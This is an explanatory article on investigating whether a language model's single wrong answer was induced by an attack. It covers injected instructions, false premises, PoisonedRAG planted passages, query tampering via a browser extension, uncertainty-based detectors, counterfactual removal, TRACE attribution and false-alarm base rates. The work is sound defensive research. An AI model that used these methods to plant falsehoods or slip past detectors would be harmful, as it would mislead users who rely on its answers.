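When Chhikara gave models a list of possible answers, they almost stopped declining to answer. For GPT-4o on SimpleQA, the share of questions without a real attempt fell from 7.9% to 0.02%. Chhikara did not test lists that omit the right answer, which an attacker would probably use. If models also choose from those lists, an attacker could turn refusals into errors, and whether anyone noticed would depend on the models' stated confidence.

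## Tests of whether a single wrong answer was induced

A low confidence figure may prompt someone to check an answer, but if the answer is wrong, they still have to work out why. They can't learn this from paired experiments, which estimate only how many errors an attack causes across a set of questions.

An investigation of a single error involves three separate questions: whether the model had the knowledge to answer correctly, whether it would have made the same error without the suspect text, and whether anyone wanted it to make the error. The answers can differ, as these examples show.

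| How a model came to say that Sydney is the capital | Had the knowledge | Text caused the error | Someone intended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It sampled an unlikely answer to the clean question | Yes | No | No |
| It repeated a travel blogger's honest mistake | Yes | Yes | No |
| It repeated a page that someone had edited to mislead it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It read a planted page, but would have said Sydney anyway | No | No | Yes |

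All four cases produce the same output, so you can't tell from the output which one occurred. Yao, Ning and colleagues (2023) showed this early on in *LLM Lies* with Vicuna-7B, a small and now outdated model. They chose a false reply in advance, that the Second World War began in September 2022, and used a search program to find two inputs that each produced it. One was an ordinary question with a few words replaced but its basic meaning kept, and the other was a string of nonsense.

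Proof that a document caused the error doesn't show that its author meant to mislead, because an honest blogger and a saboteur can publish the same sentence. Evidence of intent has to come from other sources, such as the page's edit history or the account that posted it.

### Ignorance and error despite knowledge

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, tested whether models make mistakes on questions they know how to answer. They used three small models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Each model answered every question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling, after reading three example questions with correct answers. The researchers counted a fact as known if all six responses contained the right answer and as unknown if none did. They left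 out the questions in between.

They then asked the known questions again, with one of four texts in front. The first and mildest asked for factual and precise answers. In the second, an invented person asked for help with very hard questions. The third told a story, with typing errors, about a weak student who needs only half marks to pass a test. The fourth gave three questions with wrong answers, such as helium for the element with the symbol H. The table shows how many of the known questions each model then got wrong.

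| Model | Questions | Request for facts | Invented person | Weak student | Wrong examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | TriviaQA | 4.0% | 4.1% | 4.2% | 15.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Natural Questions | 8.2% | 9.0% | 9.0% | 23.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 5.3% | 4.9% | 6.2% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions | 11.9% | 12.6% | 13.9% | 15.7% |
| Mistral 7B | TriviaQA | 4.9% | 5.9% | 6.4% | 18.3% |
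| Mistral 7B | Natural Questions | 9.7% | 12.5% | 12.3% | 21.8% |

The request for facts contains nothing false, so its column roughly shows the effect of a harmless change. Mistral, for example, correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean at first, but placed it in the Pacific after the request. On TriviaQA, Gemma's error rate was four times as high with the wrong examples as with the request. On Natural Questions, Llama's was only about four points higher, so most of its errors after the wrong examples may have had little to do with the falsehoods. The scoring may also exaggerate the smaller percentages, because models had only five tokens to give the exact answer and a few introductory words could get a correct response marked wrong.

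Simhi and colleagues then added an instruction to be factual despite any errors in the rest of the text. This corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors on known questions, but only 1% to 3% of those on unknown ones. They conclude that a better prompt can help when the model has the knowledge, but that a model without it needs an outside source. Part of this difference comes from how the questions were selected, since a model that has missed a question six times will probably miss it again. The instruction also corrected 17% to 34% of the errors made after the prompt that had already asked for facts. Other wordings worked about as well, so almost any change to the prompt may give a model another chance to answer a known question correctly.

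The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the models' internal states to separate correct answers, errors on known questions and errors on unknown ones. Its accuracy was 60% to 70% when the prompt contained wrong examples and about 50% with the other prompts. Both results are better than the 33% expected from guessing, but the classifier is too unreliable to settle a single case.

An investigator also has to test the model that gave the wrong answer, not a similar one, because two models can know the same answers and still get different questions wrong. Of the questions that both models knew and at least one got wrong, only 10% to 36% were missed by both.

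### Re-elicitation and its labels

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a test that anyone with access to a model can run. The test uses re-elicitation, which varies the wording, the instructions or the decoding method without adding information. The label for a wrong answer depends on the model's answers under all of these conditions, including the original one.

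| Label | Right answer | Expression of doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | At least once | Irrelevant |
| Expressed uncertainty | Never | At least once |
| Confabulation | Never | Never |

Kim and colleagues reserve the word "hallucination" for confident errors, so only semantic illusions and confabulations count as hallucinations under this scheme. The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology, where the classic example is a question with a false premise. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's.

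The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA without giving them documents. They used 30 paraphrases of each question, three instructions and five decoding settings. A second version added a fourth instruction, which invited the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain.

A paraphrase could give away the answer by accident, so the probability of the right answer given the paraphrase was compared with its probability given the original question. The difference was close to zero on average for both semantic illusions and confabulations. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because one successful paraphrase is enough to label an error a semantic illusion, and that paraphrase could contain a hint even when the average difference is close to zero.

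Labels based on about ten paraphrases agreed well with labels based on all 30 (Cohen's kappa of about 0.8), partly because the ten came from the same 30. Across decoding settings, Llama's responses had identical wording only 34% of the time, but their labels agreed 85% of the time. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend about ten paraphrases with greedy or low-temperature decoding. Further paraphrases can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the share of confabulations is an upper limit on how often the model cannot produce the correct answer.

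In the first version of the test, 62% of the wrong answers were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. When the model was invited to say "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. Most of the confident errors that rewording could not correct were therefore on questions where the model would express uncertainty if invited to.

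However, a semantic illusion is weak evidence that the model knows the answer. For the median illusion, Gemma answered only 17% of the paraphrases correctly (about five of 30) and Llama only 13% (about four). Some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses. A model with a one-in-ten chance of guessing correctly will get at least one right answer in ten independent tries about 65% of the time.

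Simhi and colleagues use a much stricter method. If a model gets a question right 15% of the time, it will almost certainly answer at least one of 30 paraphrases correctly, so its error counts as a semantic illusion. In six independent tries, it would get all six wrong 38% of the time and all six right only about once in 88,000 sets of six. The same question could therefore count as accessible knowledge in one study and as ignorance in the other.

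Kim and colleagues used their labels to re-evaluate 14 existing methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. None of the methods had access to the paraphrases or the labels. The table gives average results for the methods that rely on the model's uncertainty. Each correction rate is the share of detected errors that were corrected.

| Label | Missed | Missed, doubt invited | Corrected | Corrected, doubt invited |
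|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 35.6% | 35.9% | 29.5% | 30.4% |
| Confabulation | 34.2% | 50.4% | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 22.9% | 30.8% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

Without the invitation, the detectors missed semantic illusions and confabulations about equally often, so an alarm is little help in telling which of the two occurred. They were best at catching expressed uncertainty, where a user is most likely to see the doubt anyway. The 50.4% miss rate for confabulations applies to only 4% of the errors, and its standard deviation across the seven detectors was about 34 points.

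The correction rates differ much more clearly. Methods that supplied outside facts corrected about 20% of the confabulations they detected, while the others corrected few. This agrees with Simhi and colleagues' conclusion that missing knowledge needs an outside source. Researchers often skip the easier check of whether another wording would fix the error. In an audit of 91 papers on hallucination, Kim and colleagues found that 15% concluded that models needed new knowledge, and most of those had not run this check.

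### What a recovered answer shows about the cause

An induced error often resembles a semantic illusion. If the model would have answered the clean question correctly, asking that question in several wordings will usually recover the right answer. Rewording may not help if the attack replaced "I don't know" with a falsehood, or one wrong guess with another. If someone altered the travel allowance in a company's document, the model never knew the correct figure, so rewording the question will not produce it unless the investigator also supplies the original document.

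The investigator also has to remove the suspect text before asking again. If an edited page about Sydney stays in the input, the model may answer "Sydney" to ten different wordings of the question, and the induced error will look like a confabulation. The conditions in the October 2026 study vary everything except the supporting text, because its questions came without any.

Many ordinary errors are also semantic illusions. Nobody had attacked the questions in that study, but 62% of the wrong answers were recoverable, probably because the margin between the right and wrong answers was narrow.

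Recovering the right answer is therefore weak evidence of an attack. Suppose that re-elicitation recovers the right answer for 95% of induced errors and 62% of ordinary ones. A recovery then multiplies the odds that the error was induced by

$$\frac{0.95}{0.62} \approx 1.5$$

If attacks cause 1% of all wrong answers, recovering the correct answer through re-elicitation raises the probability of an attack only to about 1.5%. Failing to recover it is more informative, because that multiplies the odds by 0.05/0.38, or about 0.13, and lowers the probability to about 0.13%. The 95% recovery rate for induced errors is an assumption, but even at 100%, a recovery would multiply the odds by only 1.6.

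### Uncertainty as a sign of tampering

In *Injecting Falsehoods*, Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues (2025) tried to detect attacks from the model's uncertainty. In their scenario, someone tampers with a question on its way to the model, for instance through a malicious browser extension. They argue that companies often verify that a reply came from the model but don't protect the incoming question in the same way. The user would then receive a genuine reply to a question they didn't ask.

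The researchers took 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions, gave the models no documents, and kept only the questions that each model answered correctly. They altered these questions in three ways. The first added an instruction to answer wrongly. The second put a false statement before the question, such as that Angola gained independence from Spain rather than Portugal. GPT-4o helped write these statements by supplying a true sentence and a false answer of the same type to replace the correct one. The third used a false statement written for a different question. The models answered each altered question ten times, and the most common answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer.

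The table shows accuracy averaged over the three datasets. Before the attacks it was 100% by selection.

| Model | Instruction to answer wrongly | Relevant false statement | Unrelated statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.2% | 82.8% | 82.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.7% | 69.7% | 82.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.5% | 76.3% | 66.4% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 63.6% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 55.0% | 49.5% | 78.1% |
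| Llama 2 13B | 24.3% | 35.1% | 61.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 49.7% | 30.4% | 69.7% |

The instruction was the most effective attack overall, with an average success rate of 55%, compared with 43% for the relevant false statement and 26% for the unrelated one. Against GPT-4o-mini it succeeded 85% of the time, the highest success rate in the paper's abstract. Fastowski and colleagues suggest that this model is especially good at following instructions. If so, its wrong answers came from following the instruction and had little to do with its factual knowledge.

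The unrelated statement is close to a matched control for the relevant one, since both come from the same collection of false sentences. For Phi-3.5-mini, the relevant falsehood lowered accuracy by 39 points more than the unrelated one, so its content clearly mattered. The two had the same effect on GPT-4o, and the unrelated statement lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy more, so there is no sign that either model tended to adopt the relevant falsehood. The paper also reports no second run of the unaltered questions, so some of the lost accuracy may come from right answers that would have changed on a rerun anyway.

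The researchers then calculated three measures of uncertainty from the token probabilities. One was the average probability of the tokens in the answer, and another was perplexity, which rises as the chosen tokens become less probable. The third was entropy, which rises when the model spreads probability over more alternatives. For an answer of T tokens, using the ten most probable tokens at each step,

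$$H = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{10} p_{t,i}\log p_{t,i}$$

The table shows the average entropy for four of the models on Natural Questions.

| Model | No attack | Instruction to answer wrongly | Relevant false statement | Unrelated statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.34 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
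| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.37 |

The instruction more than doubled the entropy in all four. This is expected, because a question has one right answer and many wrong ones, and the instruction doesn't specify which wrong one to give. The relevant false statement, which does specify a wrong answer, changed the entropy very little. Phi-3.5-mini became slightly more certain on all three datasets, although it was the model that this attack misled most often.

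Fastowski and colleagues nevertheless conclude that attacks increase uncertainty, and they report that the models were more uncertain when an attack succeeded than when it failed. But their chart of this comparison shows only the size of the difference, so readers can't tell from it whether the wrong answers were more or less certain in each case.

Finally, they trained random forest classifiers, which combine the votes of many decision trees, to tell attacked questions from unattacked ones using the three measures. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen attacked case a higher score than a randomly chosen unattacked one. Guessing gives 50%. Averaged over the models, the AUC was 94.8% for the instruction, 86.7% for the relevant false statement and 89% for the unrelated statement. A classifier that had to recognize all three attacks at once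 did worse.

These figures don't show that the classifiers detect manipulation. The comparison cases were plain questions, apparently only ones the model had answered correctly, so a classifier could score well by flagging any added text or any hesitant answer. It might also flag an ordinary error on an unaltered question. The result for unrelated statements supports this concern, because the classifiers detected them slightly more easily than relevant falsehoods, even though unrelated statements don't steer the model toward any particular answer. The classifiers would probably also flag a question with a stray sentence accidentally pasted before it. A better test would include harmless instructions, true statements and questions that the model gets wrong unaided.

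The classifiers also did surprisingly well on relevant falsehoods, given that the average entropy barely changed. The distribution of entropy values may have changed more than the average did. The researchers also added synthetic examples to balance the data, but their description doesn't make clear whether they did this before setting aside the test cases. If they did, the test would have been too easy.

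The classifiers would probably fail against an attacker who knew about them. Fastowski and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might choose alterations that avoid raising the model's uncertainty. The results for Phi-3.5-mini suggest that even a plain false statement, not designed to avoid this rise, can do so. The decision models tested on false web comments also made many errors with high confidence. All seven models in this experiment date from 2024 or earlier.

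### Removing the suspect text

Counterfactual removal is a more direct test of cause. The investigator deletes a suspect sentence or document and asks the question again, running each version several times. Suppose a chatbot answers "Sydney" in 18 of 20 runs when it reads five pages, one of them suspect. Without the suspect page, it answers "Sydney" in 1 of 20 runs. As a matched control, the investigator instead removes a harmless page of similar length, and the chatbot still answers "Sydney" 17 times.

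If p₁ is the error rate with the suspect page and p₀ the rate without it, the share of the errors that would not have happened without the page is at least

$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1} = \frac{0.90 - 0.05}{0.90} \approx 94\%$$

Any one of those wrong answers was therefore very probably induced by the page, although 20 runs give only rough estimates of the two rates. Replacing the false claim with the true one, instead of deleting the page, would show more precisely whether the claim itself caused the errors.

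Removing one document at a time can fail when several support the same falsehood. In a PoisonedRAG attack with five planted passages, deleting any one leaves four, so the answer may not change and each passage will appear to have had no effect. The investigator then has to remove groups of documents. Five documents have 32 possible subsets and ten have 1,024, so testing every subset soon takes a lot of computation.

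Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, propose a cheaper method called TRACE, which looks for influential words that several documents share. It estimates how strongly each token in a document affects the probability that the model will produce a certain phrase y. If xᵢ is the list of numbers that represents token i, the token's influence is the length of the gradient:

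$$\text{Influence}(x_i) = \|\nabla_{x_i} \log P(y \mid x_{1:n})\|_2$$

In the first stage, the target output y is a stock phrase that introduces an answer. TRACE finds the five most influential tokens in each retrieved document, ignoring punctuation, common words and words from the question. It joins neighboring tokens into phrases and keeps those that appear in enough of the documents. In the second stage, each remaining phrase becomes y, and TRACE looks for the tokens that most affect the probability of producing it. If the same influential tokens recur in enough documents, TRACE raises an alarm. Because it never deletes anything, the method offers a clue about cause rather than a direct test of it.

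TRACE was tested on PoisonedRAG attacks against six small open models, with five planted passages per question and five passages retrieved. With sensitive settings, it detected more than 90% of the attacks in almost every test. With stricter settings, its overall false alarm rate was 7.7%. A user can't get both results at once because they require different settings. A balanced setting detected about 88% of the attacks and raised false alarms on about 13% of clean questions.

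TRACE can also reveal the answer the attacker wanted, which gives an investigator something specific to check. With the sensitive settings, its final list included at least part of that answer for about 90% of the questions from Natural Questions and MS MARCO and more than 70% of those from HotpotQA. The analysis took about a second per question on most of the models, but it requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on a commercial chatbot.

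Clean documents also agree with one another, and TRACE often flags their agreement as an attack. Chen and colleagues collected 17 clean sets in which at least three passages supported the correct answer. Across three models, TRACE's false alarm rate on these sets was 39%, three times the usual rate. They state that TRACE cannot tell whether agreement is benign or malicious. TRACE also isn't designed to catch a single planted document, since it relies on repetition across documents.

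### How many alarms are real

Even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose attackers tamper with 1 query in 1,000, and a detector catches 90% of the attacked queries and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. Out of a million queries, it would flag 900 attacked ones and 49,950 clean ones, so only about 1.8% of the flagged queries would have been attacked.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
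|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Clean | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |
| Total | 50,850 | 949,150 | 1,000,000 |

The share of alarms that are real is

$$P(\text{attacked} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{900}{50{,}850} \approx 1.8\%$$

About 1 in 56 alarms is for a query that was attacked. Some attacks fail, so fewer than 1.8% of alarms would involve an induced error. Only about 1 in 9,500 unflagged queries was attacked, but the rate is already low across all queries, at 1 in 1,000.

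With TRACE's balanced settings and the same attack rate, only about 1 in 150 alarms would be real. Chen and colleagues raise this problem and recommend using TRACE to select cases for further checks, not to block answers automatically.

Reducing false alarms would help far more than detecting more attacks. If the detector in the table caught every attack, the share of alarms that are real would rise only from 1.8% to 2.0%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%. A detector's AUC doesn't show whether it can achieve this, because AUC averages the detection rate over all false alarm rates, including ones far too high to be useful.

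The result also depends heavily on how common attacks are. If attackers tampered with one query in ten on some contested topic, two-thirds of the same detector's alarms would be real. An attack is also more likely when the answer is known to be wrong. If attackers tampered with one query in a thousand, half of the attacks succeeded, and the model got 5% of clean queries wrong, a million queries would include about 500 induced errors and 50,000 ordinary ones. About 1% of the wrong answers would then be induced, ten times the share of queries that were attacked.

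A second detector with the same error rates would raise the share of real alarms from 1.8% to about 24%, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Two detectors that both rely on token probabilities would probably make many of the same mistakes. Counterfactual removal is a better second step because it tests the cause directly, and a company would need to run it on only the 5% of queries the first detector flagged. But legitimate pages change answers too, so someone would still have to read the page that changed the answer and trace its source.
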